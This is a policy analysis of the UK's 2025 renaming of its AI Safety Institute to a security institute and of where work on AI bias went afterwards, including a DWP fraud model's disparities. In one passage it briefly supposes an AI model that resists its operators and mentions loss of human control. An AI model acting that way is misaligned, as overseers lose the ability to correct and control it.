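In March 2025, after the announcement, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which two thirds said they had encountered AI-related harm at least a few times. The most common harms were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%), according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). These results partly support the new remit, because Kyle had told the AI Security Institute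 to study crimes including fraud, which criminals use deepfakes to commit. The first figure is harder to reconcile with the remit, since many readers took the removed term "freedom of speech" to cover false information.

Bias isn't among those three harms, but people can only report what they notice, and a rejected applicant can't see how the software treated anyone else. Only 18% of respondents had heard that officials use AI in assessing welfare benefits, while 90% knew about facial recognition in policing. When people know about a system that might treat them unfairly, the groups with most reason to worry are more concerned. Facial recognition concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the general population. The researchers had recruited extra people from minority ethnic groups, which makes these differences more reliable than they would be in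 an ordinary poll.

Later polling favoured the critics more clearly. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 adults. Its associate director, Imogen Parker (2025), reported in *Great (public) expectations* that 89% thought AI products should be held back until they were proved safe, even if this slowed things down, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Most (84%) worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. In the same poll, 91% said it was important for AI to treat people fairly, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. NatCen, a social research organisation, found that about 7 in 10 people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, and that people across the political spectrum shared this view.

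These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because the Ada Lovelace Institute argues for regulation and few people would tell any pollster that AI needn't treat them fairly. More importantly, nobody asked respondents what a government testing institute should work on, and most of them had probably never heard of this one. The polls make it unlikely that the public is indifferent to unfair AI, but they can't refute Kyle's narrower claim about what people expect from "an Institute like this". Kyle had also made that claim hard to test by renaming the institute, since most people would expect a security institute to work on security.

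Kyle and Birtwistle agreed that public distrust would slow the adoption of AI. Kyle told his Munich audience that businesses will only use these technologies if they can trust them, and gave this as a reason to test for security risks. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction on bias could turn public opinion against AI altogether. Birtwistle's examples supported the argument about trust better, because they involved systems that had already gone wrong in public. A government that wanted faster adoption therefore had its own reason to keep testing for bias.

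### Weapons, secrecy and recruitment

The most convincing reason for a narrower remit is that it makes sense for a government team with too few people for everything to do the work that nobody else can. Before the renaming, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in the Institute's 2023 founding paper that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires "access to very sensitive knowledge". To judge whether a chatbot's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, for example, a tester has to know which steps people usually fail at, and governments keep that information secret. A test for bias needs no such knowledge, and the Institute's own career-advice experiment used invented teenagers.

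Narayan also cited recruitment, telling the committee he was "sure" the new name had affected the Institute's ability to attract particular kinds of talent. He said its new leaders had come from jobs involving national security assessments. Someone from an intelligence agency might plausibly prefer to join a security institute rather than a safety institute. But he offered no figures, and his phrasing sounds more like a guess than a report of something officials had measured.

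Kyle could have hired the weapons specialists and set up the criminal misuse team without ruling out work on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute went on studying people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which, like studying bias, requires no secret knowledge. Its early access to models would still have given it an advantage over universities in testing for bias.

Ministers could have made a better argument, based on secrecy, than the one they made. Kyle planned to share test results with allies but not with the public. That is sensible for methods of getting round a model's safeguards, but employers need evidence of bias before they buy a tool, and rejected applicants need it in order to complain. On this view, a regulator or a university is better placed to run bias tests. However, the Institute had published its two tests in 2024, so it did not have to keep this kind of work secret.

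Narayan also told the committee that he welcomed a change in the international debate. He said a small elite had discussed very long-term risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, whereas governments at the Indian summit he had just attended were talking about harms that people experience now. His examples were child safety and violence against women and girls. Someone whom a biased system wrongly flags for fraud is also harmed now. His preference for addressing present-day harms is therefore, if anything, a reason to return bias to the institute's remit, and he didn't explain why his argument should exclude it.

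Some people in the security industry welcomed the renaming. Suzanne Button, a regional technology chief at the software company Elastic, told SC UK that it was a pragmatic approach to tangible, immediate risks. Her examples included the use of AI to spread misinformation and manipulate public debate, so she was endorsing stronger security work rather than the removal of bias and freedom of speech from the remit.

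Outright praise for dropping bias is hard to find among academics and safety researchers. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, came fairly close. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), it wrote that the merit of preventing bias "can be debated", and it didn't mind if American policymakers copied the new name. But it objected that safety covers harm in general while security usually implies an attacker, so an institute that looks only for attackers will miss systems that fail by themselves. The group compared this to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. It was concerned about AI that malfunctions while managing water supplies, electricity grids or financial markets.

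The comparison is a good one, but part of it is misdirected. In Munich, Kyle had said that the Institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, a danger that involves no attacker. The UK government left this out of the press release, which gave weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse as examples. Meyer, too, had written that the Institute no longer appeared to be looking at the risk of AI "running amok". Anyone who relied on the press release could easily have thought the remit had been cut more than it had.

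Kyle's decision to keep loss of control in the remit also weakens the idea that "security" defines its limits. A model that resists its operators and a model that discriminates against job applicants are both faulty products that can cause harm without a criminal's involvement, yet he kept the first risk and dropped the second. He may well have thought loss of control far more serious, and he may have thought bias too political, but the new name doesn't explain why he treated them differently.

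### Ethics, defence and growth

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, objected on principle. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development", in comments that The Independent published. "Another" probably referred to the government's refusal to sign an international statement on AI in Paris, which the charity had criticised three days earlier in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

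Dudfield argued that if the government stopped asking what data developers use to train their models, the most powerful internet platforms would decide this in private. He was right that nobody else in government had an obvious duty to check. But the Institute had never announced any tool for examining training data, and it had no power to demand the data from a company. Parliament would have had to pass a law to give Dudfield what he wanted, even if the Institute had kept its old name.

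In a statement for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of the technology industry, its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), concentrated on the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and did not mention bias. She saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence, and she considered them too unreliable for that use. She wrote that the models have security weaknesses and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the AI Security Institute might investigate these problems, but feared that it would test superficially and give military systems "a clean chit" before they were ready.

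Khlaaf also objected that evaluation was not insulated from partnerships with industry. That objection would have been just as strong if Kyle had left bias in the remit. On the day it renamed the Institute, the government announced such a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the Institute tests, to explore how Claude could help public services. A separate team in DSIT, the Sovereign AI unit, had negotiated the agreement, and The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* reported that it was not legally binding and would not affect later procurement decisions. Even so, the same department was hoping for Anthropic's help with economic growth while employing the people who looked for faults in Anthropic's products. Full insulation would be difficult while the Institute depends on developers for access.

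Bhatti, by contrast, thought that both names missed the point and that the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute", a global centre for good practice in using AI. She argued that China, France and the United States were concentrating on adoption, and that the Paris summit had raised doubts about whether a safety institute was still relevant. ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) carried her statement on the day of the announcement, when her view was a reasonable reading of the mood.

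Her proposal has held up poorly, since by the end of 2026 ministers had given the Institute more money and more tasks. A body that exists to spread the use of AI has an incentive to overlook faults in AI, so companies and other governments would have trusted the Institute's test results less. Other parts of government were already promoting adoption under the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

### The charge that Kyle was pleasing Washington

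Meyer wrote that the Institute's new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump's approach to AI. The Stack said the change aligned the UK with the United States. Rachovitsa later came to the same view, which Kyle's department has never accepted.

The timing invites suspicion. Trump rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI safeguards within weeks of returning to office in January 2025. On 11 February the UK and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which some 60 other governments signed. Vice President J. D. Vance said at the summit that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. Three days after the refusal, Kyle removed "safety" from the Institute's name.

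But the two governments seem to have refused for nearly opposite reasons, as the Law Gazette noted. Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions of national security, while Vance warned against an "overly precautionary" approach to regulation. Kyle said in his ITN interview that Britain had supported the vast majority of the Paris text and had signed all the other agreements there. Britain may not have given its real reason, though, since a complaint about weak security language would have been a convenient way to side with the Americans without endorsing Vance.

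Kyle was also not copying the US government, which renamed its own AI Safety Institute after he had renamed the UK's. The US institute still had its name in late May 2025, when Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept the word "safety". It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Kyle may have guessed that the US would drop the word, since some in Congress were already considering it. A bill from the previous year would have created a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

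The closest American parallel to the exclusion of bias came in 2025. According to Rachovitsa, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US institute's parent agency, told scientists who work with the institute as outside partners to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. This is good evidence that US officials disliked the subject, but it doesn't show what Kyle was thinking, because the UK government could have dropped bias without regard to US views.

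The best evidence of the government's motive concerns a different decision, the delay of a law Labour had promised on the most powerful AI models. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) recounts that anonymous Labour sources told the Guardian in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. Onwurah said that her committee had asked Vallance whether the missing bill was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European rules. A DSIT spokesperson said that the government still intended to bring forward AI legislation, was refining its proposals and would launch a public consultation. *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, a commentary from Queen Mary University of London, notes that the press explained the wider change of direction partly as an effort to avoid US tariffs. No official or leaked document has yet tied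 the exclusion of bias from the institute's remit to American pressure, though a government willing to delay a bill to please the Trump administration might also have changed the remit for that reason.

Narayan did not mention the United States when he explained the new name in 2026. This is weak evidence that the United States had no influence on the change, since a minister would be unlikely to volunteer that in public.

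Trump's influence cannot explain why the Institute stopped testing for bias, because its staff turned away from that work in February 2024, under Sunak and nine months before Trump's election. It might explain why Kyle announced the change a year later, and why he worded it as he did. The reference to freedom of speech is the oddest part of the announcement. No government had ever asked the Institute to police what people say, so Kyle was denying something that few people in Britain had alleged. American conservatives, however, had complained for years that work on bias and misinformation was a cover for censorship. A US executive order that Rachovitsa quotes calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Kyle's pairing of bias with speech would have reassured an audience with those worries. Some British voters share them, so the wording does not prove American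 influence, but it is better evidence of it than the timing.

Britain has since seemed more willing to adopt American terminology abroad than to give up joint testing. The UK and the United States jointly proposed a new name for the international network of AI safety institutes, which the other members had rejected by November 2025. The director of South Korea's institute said in response to the new policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The United States stayed away from the network's second and third joint testing exercises, but the UK took part and helped to lead them.

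## The programmes the government said would deal with bias

Kyle cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge to Parliament on 24 February 2025 as part of his department's work on bias. The scheme then had at most five weeks left to run. His other example, AI assurance, has grown since then, but it is a private market in which nobody has to buy a test for bias. Both came out of a small government data ethics unit, which DSIT had split among three teams a month before Kyle wrote his letter.

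### The Fairness Innovation Challenge

DSIT launched the challenge in October 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. Four teams shared just over £465,000, about as much as the Institute receives every two and a half days. DSIT reported the funding and results in *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), nine months after the scheme ended.

The department wanted to help organisations past three obstacles. Testing for bias usually means knowing people's sex, ethnicity or disability, and organisations find it hard to collect these details lawfully and without alarming people. They also have to choose a fairness metric, a formula that turns one idea of equal treatment between groups into a number, and there was little guidance on which to choose. Some technical fixes for bias may also be unlawful. For example, if a developer gives extra weight in training to records from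 a disadvantaged group, a court might see that as positive discrimination.

The Open University examined its own system, OUAnalyse, which predicts how students will do and alerts their tutors. It supports more than 200,000 students. After comparing several metrics, the team settled on two:

- **Statistical parity difference:** the share of one group that the system flags, minus the share of the other group that it flags.
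- **Equal opportunity:** the same comparison, but only among people for whom a flag would be correct.

The two metrics can give different results. Suppose that 40 of every 100 disabled students on a module would fail without help, compared with 20 of every 100 other students, and that a perfect system flags exactly those students. It satisfies equal opportunity, because it finds everyone who needs help in both groups, but the statistical parity difference is 20 percentage points. Whether that is unfair depends on how tutors respond to a flag. The extra flags benefit disabled students if tutors call to offer help, but harm them if tutors start to expect less of them. The team concluded that a university should decide what it means by equity before it picks a metric.

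The team found gender and disability bias on the two metrics it chose. The bias varied between modules, so a single check on the whole system could have missed some of it. DSIT did not publish the size of the differences. Tutors in the team's focus groups generally trusted the alerts, and the researchers concluded that training and professional judgement helped stop tutors from following the alerts uncritically. The team also piloted a version that shows students the predictions about them, which lets them challenge wrong ones.

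King's College London worked on CogStack Foresight, which forecasts the medical codes that will appear next in a patient's record. Hospitals were piloting it as an early warning of cardiac arrest. The team analysed its performance on more than 10,000 patient records and found that it did worse for patients with short records, such as younger people and emergency admissions. It relied on coded entries such as diagnoses and gave too little weight to measurements such as blood tests and vital signs. The hospital data also contained too few women with cardiac arrest, because hospitals had been worse at identifying it in women.

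To help patients with short records, the researchers redesigned how the model reads records, and its accuracy then held steady across records of any length. To correct the bias against women, they connected the model to a knowledge graph, a map of medical facts and the links between them, built from clinical guidelines. The model could then base its predictions on recommended practice as well as past cases.

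There is little evidence that this second repair worked. Clinicians at a workshop agreed with the improved model in about 90% of test cases, but DSIT gave no separate results for men and women. Doctors who tend to miss cardiac arrest in women could also easily agree with a model that makes the same mistake.

The Alan Turing Institute tested FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text as positive or negative, which investors can use to help decide where to put money. The team first tested it on thousands of generated statements about particular countries in which the bias was explicit, and then on real news, where any bias would be harder to spot. They compared the model's performance on text about the Global North and the Global South. One of their metrics was equalised odds, which requires equal opportunity and also that false alarms be equally common in both groups. They found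 no significant disparity, but the model performed inconsistently on real news, and adding a strongly positive sentence or a large number could change its classification, which someone could exploit to mislead investors.

DSIT nevertheless wrote that "all projects detected some level of bias". That overstates the FinBERT result. A large number can make the model give a wrong answer, but this fault favours no group unless such numbers appear more often in one group's news. The claim fits the other three projects better, including the fourth, in which a company found racial and gender bias in language models that ranked CVs. Even so, all four teams had applied for money to deal with bias and presumably chose systems where they expected to find it, so the results are a poor guide to how common bias is elsewhere.

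The Institute would almost certainly never have tested OUAnalyse, Foresight or FinBERT, because they are not advanced AI, so Kyle was right that the work on them belonged elsewhere. But the CV project compared nine general-purpose language models, and the Institute could have run a similar test itself.

The two regulators that could act on such findings took part only as advisers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission used the challenge to learn how bias in an AI system could become unlawful discrimination. The Information Commissioner's Office told the teams that the law sets an extra condition for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, but that this is no reason to avoid the data when a project needs it. This advice helps organisations that thought data protection law stopped them from checking for bias. But the teams had all volunteered, and an organisation that did not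 want to know whether its system was biased did not have to apply.

The teams produced some free tools. The Turing team's tool helps developers record and share what they know about a model's fairness while they are building it. DSIT hoped the lessons would inform later work, but it didn't announce a second round when it published the findings. Narayan was still citing the challenge in November 2025, eight months after it ended. By then the department had announced a fund for testing AI that was more than 20 times as large but had a different purpose.

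### AI assurance and what it covers

AI assurance works somewhat like financial auditing. A company that builds or uses an AI system checks it against a standard, or pays an outside firm to do so, and the result is supposed to reassure customers, investors or the public. An outside firm may see only the paperwork, or it may get full access to the training data and the model's inner workings. To audit for bias, the firm also needs real or synthetic data on the groups it is comparing. It must then choose a metric, as the Open University did.

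Firms can check for bias. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives "bias audit" as an example of an assurance process. It also describes a British Standards Institution service that tests algorithms and datasets using an international standard on measuring bias. However, the roadmap does not require anyone to order such an audit.

The government estimated that 524 companies were selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, and that the industry employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. Firms independent of the companies they check made up a relatively small part of it. Ministers thought the market could grow more than eighteenfold, to £18.8 billion by 2035, if the barriers to using AI came down. Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, spoke of sixfold growth over the next decade. The forecasts differ too widely to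 be very reliable.

Ministers acknowledged that the quality of services in the AI assurance market was unclear, and that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, was issuing the existing certificates of competence in the field. They cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Companies often refuse to show auditors what they need to see, either to protect commercial secrets or because they don't realise that their systems carry risks.

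The government decided to start with individual auditors. It considered certifying their methods and accrediting their firms, but judged the market too young for either, and it left the certification of AI products outside the plan's scope. If the plan succeeds, employers will eventually be able to hire a qualified auditor, but there will still be no official mark showing that a hiring tool treats applicants fairly.

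DSIT convened a consortium in June 2026 to lay the groundwork for this profession. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, and its *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the members. The consortium has an initial term of one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and an account of the information that auditors need. In *One year on* (2026), an announcement for a September meeting about the roadmap, the trade body techUK wrote that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

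The larger sum is the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. Ministers set it up to find ways to deal with risks from "high-capability" AI, and the OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes the same focus. That focus is much closer to the Institute's own subject than to a university's student alerts or a hospital's warning system. The roadmap mentions the Fairness Innovation Challenge as earlier work on assurance but includes no new money specifically for bias.

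The fund's main project so far is the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. NPL called the centre a "cornerstone" of the fund. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), values the contract at £10.5 million before tax over four years from April 2026. That is close to the fund's whole budget, so it's unclear how much is left for anyone else. DSIT had promised to take applications from spring 2026, but in September techUK was still discussing what the fund should support "as it opens".

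Neither the contract notice nor NPL's announcement mentions bias or fairness. An NPL scientist who tests how the accuracy of police facial recognition varies between demographic groups was on the programme for the centre's November launch, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*. The centre could draw on that experience if it chose to study bias, but its contract sets targets only for the number of research papers, joint projects and events.

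In a market like this, an assurance firm tests what its customer pays it to test, and the customer will usually decide who sees the result. Employers that fear the result of a bias audit therefore have the least reason to order one. The Institute also depends on consent, but it decides which models to ask for, and it can run the same test on several and publish the comparison. Sophie Carr, whose consultancy worked on the CV project, wrote in DSIT's own findings of "a pressing need for standardised oversight".

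Assurance has a clear advantage over laboratory tests because an auditor can examine a tool inside the company that uses it. Customers may also come to insist on it. techUK reported that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of assurance. That pressure will probably work better for failures that cost money, such as data leaks, than for unfair treatment, because rejected applicants who never find out that the software marked them down won't sue, and the company's insurer will have nothing to pay.

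Ministers did not expect the Institute to fill the gap. They wrote in the roadmap that its work focuses on the security risks of advanced AI and on evaluations by developers, not on assurance among everyone who builds, sells or uses AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri later proposed that the Institute support the assurance market, which would have reversed that division of labour.

### The data ethics unit behind both programmes

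The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to look for gaps in the governance of AI and data and advise on how to fill them. The centre started the Fairness Innovation Challenge and published the government's early work on assurance. The Institute was meant to build on the work of the centre and other bodies.

The centre was already losing its independence when ministers founded the Institute. DSIT closed the centre's outside advisory board on 9 September 2023 without announcing it, two months before the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* quoted a former member who had assumed that the centre would become an arm's-length body or gain a statutory basis. Instead, DSIT had taken full control of it. The former member thought that the Prime Minister's office now cared mostly about existential risks, and that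 these were easier to discuss because nobody had to look closely at how officials were already using AI. DSIT replied that the board's members had served fixed terms and that it wanted advice from a wider group of experts.

In 2024 the centre became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, said in a parliamentary answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025), that its remit did not change. But the new name no longer included the word "ethics", a year before Kyle removed "safety" from the Institute's name.

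On 22 January 2025, in Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the unit announced that DSIT was dividing its work and staff:

- Work with public bodies on responsible AI and on transparency about algorithms went to the Government Digital Service, which builds and runs shared online services for government.
- AI assurance went to the new AI Opportunities Unit.
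- Research on public attitudes went to a team that helps people get online.

Murray (2025), in *Innovation*, gave Parliament almost the same list that October. Neither version mentions bias. Presumably the Government Digital Service was responsible for dealing with bias when a public body used the AI, and the AI Opportunities Unit when a company did.

The government says it embedded this work rather than ending it. Officials said the change would strengthen DSIT's attention to ethics by placing specialists "close to work to drive adoption". This argument has some merit, because a separate ethics unit often hears about a project after the engineers have made the important choices, and other departments can ignore its advice. The former board member complained that few public bodies had adopted the centre's transparency standard and that ministers had not promoted it. The standard now sets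 out what government departments must disclose about the algorithms they use, so this part of the centre's work has more force than it had when the centre was intact.

It is harder to tell whether anyone still works on bias. An MP asked how many staff the unit had and how many people now did equivalent work. Murray (2025), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit: Staff*, put the unit at about 32.9 full-time posts in spring 2024 but gave no current figure. He said there was "no direct equivalence" between the unit's functions and those of the Government Digital Service, though a day earlier he had told Parliament that part of the unit's work had moved there. Both statements may be accurate, since the Government Digital Service merged the work with that of another ethics team. But without a current figure, Parliament can't check whether he has cut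 the number of people doing this work.

Ethics specialists placed in teams that exist to spread the use of AI also report to managers who have a reason to move quickly. The specialists may still object, but the old unit could disagree with an adoption team without disagreeing with its own manager.

When DSIT split the unit, it also promised a Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which first met more than a year later, in March 2026. Its chair, Jeni Tennison, runs Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data. In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), she listed equity as one part of responsible AI. By then, the panel had begun advising on real projects, including AI tutors for school pupils, early enough to affect their design.

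Tennison also said that the panel is a pilot, that it is "not a governance body", and that it cannot give assurance that public bodies are using AI responsibly. Nor can it represent everyone affected by AI in public services. The panel is the best evidence for the government's claim that work on bias continues, but it doesn't test systems for bias, and departments don't have to follow its advice.

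### The Alan Turing Institute's turn to defence

The Turing Institute had more to do with bias than most of the bodies ministers mentioned. It ran the FinBERT project. It also studied for DSIT which skills AI auditors need, and concluded that they must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to ‘shift focus towards defence and security’* noted that the institute had recently deepened its research on algorithmic fairness as part of its strategy.

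In July 2025, five months after renaming the AI Security Institute, Kyle wrote to the Turing Institute's chair, Douglas Gurr. He wanted defence and national security at the core of the Turing Institute's work. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* quoted his instruction that its "current non-defence activity would need to be reoriented". The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reported that he also suggested a change of leadership.

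The Turing Institute is a charity funded largely by public money, including a £100 million grant from 2024, and Kyle told it that future funding would depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter, as Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reported. Staff had already alleged that he was threatening to withdraw its funding. On 15 August, Gurr and the chief executive, Jean Innes, agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign technology, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025).

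The institute then removed 78 projects from its portfolio. That number includes projects that had finished as well as ones the institute cut, and The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov’s defence, security and sovereignty* reported that others would continue as separate ventures. Before Kyle's letter, the institute had already announced that it was closing 21 projects and reviewing five more, as part of a plan to concentrate on fewer subjects. It's therefore unclear from the total how much fairness research the institute lost, or how much of that it would have kept without Kyle's letter.

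In November 2026 the institute still had a research theme called Trustworthy and Assured AI, led by Christopher Burr, who had earlier founded a free software platform for "trustworthy and ethical assurance". The theme now concentrates on AI for critical infrastructure, and its first project is in air traffic control. Burr's team still tries to show that AI systems deserve trust, but testing whether air traffic software works safely is unlikely to reveal much about discrimination.

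George Williamson, who was leading the Alan Turing Institute by October 2026, argued that the UK needs its own sovereign AI because foreign suppliers could cut off access to theirs (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). The next month, an academic review found that the institute was on the right trajectory after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). The institute is unlikely to turn back towards fairness while its current direction is winning approval.

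Responsible AI UK (UK RAi), which the government had named in 2023 alongside the data ethics centre, reported in 2025 that it was still funding university research to reduce bias in AI systems and data. Its researchers can publish what they find, but like the assurance firms, they need permission to look inside a commercial product.

### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham broke up DSIT on 21 July 2026, soon after he became Prime Minister. The department had, at least on paper, held everything Kyle had described to Parliament: the Institute, the assurance policy and what remained of the data ethics unit. Responsibility for them is now split between different ministers.

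| Work | Before January 2025 | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of advanced AI | The Institute, in DSIT | The Institute, in DSIT | The Institute, in the Cabinet Office |
| Responsible AI in public bodies | Data ethics unit, in DSIT | Government Digital Service, in DSIT | Government Digital Service, in the culture department |
| AI assurance | Data ethics unit, in DSIT | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | Not announced; probably the business department |
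| Grants for work on bias | Fairness Innovation Challenge | Ended March 2025 | None announced |

The Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector. Burnham created an AI Taskforce there and made Lord Vallance its chair. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and bringing growth to the whole country, and does not mention bias or discrimination.

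This arrangement undermines the argument for splitting the data ethics unit. DSIT had moved the unit's public-sector specialists into the Government Digital Service to work alongside the people introducing AI. Burnham then moved the Government Digital Service to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and gave the Cabinet Office the job of introducing AI. Unless the specialists moved separately, they are once again in a different department from the people they are meant to influence. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) warned more generally that separating AI policy from digital and data policy would make good decisions harder.

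The UK government's fact sheet on the changes does not mention AI assurance. The best clue to which department is now responsible for it comes from the launch of the Centre for AI Measurement, where the government's keynote speaker was to be an official from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. She leads on the use of AI across the economy and the growth of the AI industry. According to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*, the same department now oversees NPL. If assurance did move there, it now belongs to a department whose main purpose is to help business grow.

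Some of the people who knew the subject have also left their government departments. Emily Campbell-Ratcliffe, who led AI assurance at the data ethics unit, now works for Frontier Economics, a consultancy. Stacie Hoffmann, once DSIT's head of digital standards, runs the measurement centre at NPL. Both still work on the problem, and the assurance market may benefit from their moves.

Burnham had reasons for the reorganisation unrelated to bias. Ministers said that AI was too important to leave to one department and needed direction from the centre. Narayan, the AI minister, gained the right to attend Cabinet, where he could in theory get other departments to take unfair AI seriously more easily than a junior minister in DSIT could. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, welcomed his promotion but worried that the upheaval would disrupt work on AI regulation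 and governance.

Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* (2026) pointed out that ministers had also not said who would take over data policy, although DSIT had opened a consultation on data flows six days before its abolition. On 3 August, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to all three successor departments about the changes (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office*, 2026). The silence on bias is therefore more likely to be an oversight in a hurried reorganisation than a decision to abandon the subject.

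But ministers did assign some social harms to a department. They gave the culture department online safety and "mis- and disinformation", which cover much of what people feared Kyle had dropped under the heading of free speech. They also moved the Office for Equality and Opportunity, which handles equality policy, to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, without mentioning AI. The business department probably has assurance, the culture department has the advisers on responsible AI, and the Cabinet Office has the scientists who can test the models. The government did not make any of these four departments responsible for bias in AI.

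## Bias in welfare checks and police face matching

No government department is responsible for bias in AI, so public bodies mostly have to check their own systems. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested a model used to detect fraud in benefit claims, and the Home Office paid a laboratory to test the software that police use to match faces. The tests found differences between groups in both systems, and in each case officials knew more than a year before the public did. Officials defended both systems by saying that a person makes the final decision.

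### How the welfare model works

Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance to live on until then. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Some applicants lie about their circumstances to get an advance, so DWP uses a machine-learning model to pick out suspicious requests.

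The model learned from past requests which features of a claim tend to go with fraud. It uses the details of each new claim to calculate how likely the request is to be fraudulent. High-risk requests go to a DWP employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines them. The employee also receives some requests that the model rated low risk, and doesn't know how the model rated each one.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model finds fraud about three times as efficiently as random checks. DWP argued that the alternative was to demand evidence from everyone before paying, which would delay honest claimants too. That is a good reason to target checks, but it doesn't justify targeting some groups more than the evidence supports. DWP estimated fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 at between zero and £60 million, a range too wide to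 show how much the model saves.

### Which claimants the model flagged

DWP had tested the model for fairness several times since at least July 2023 and found statistically significant differences each time, according to Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims*. Outsiders learned of this at the end of 2024, when DWP released an 11-page analysis to the Public Law Project, a legal charity, under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP had redacted how these characteristics affected the results, as Tech Monitor noted, so readers couldn't tell which groups fared worse.

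The Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. In response, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The assessment of July 2025 contains these figures, in which 1 means that the two groups fared the same:

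| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
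| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its flags on the older group were correct only slightly more than half as often. Hardly anyone over 66 can claim Universal Credit, and that group made up only 0.1% of the data, so the extreme figure for them may be unreliable.

The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. If the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, non-UK nationals are also about 2.27 times as likely to have a request wrongly flagged.

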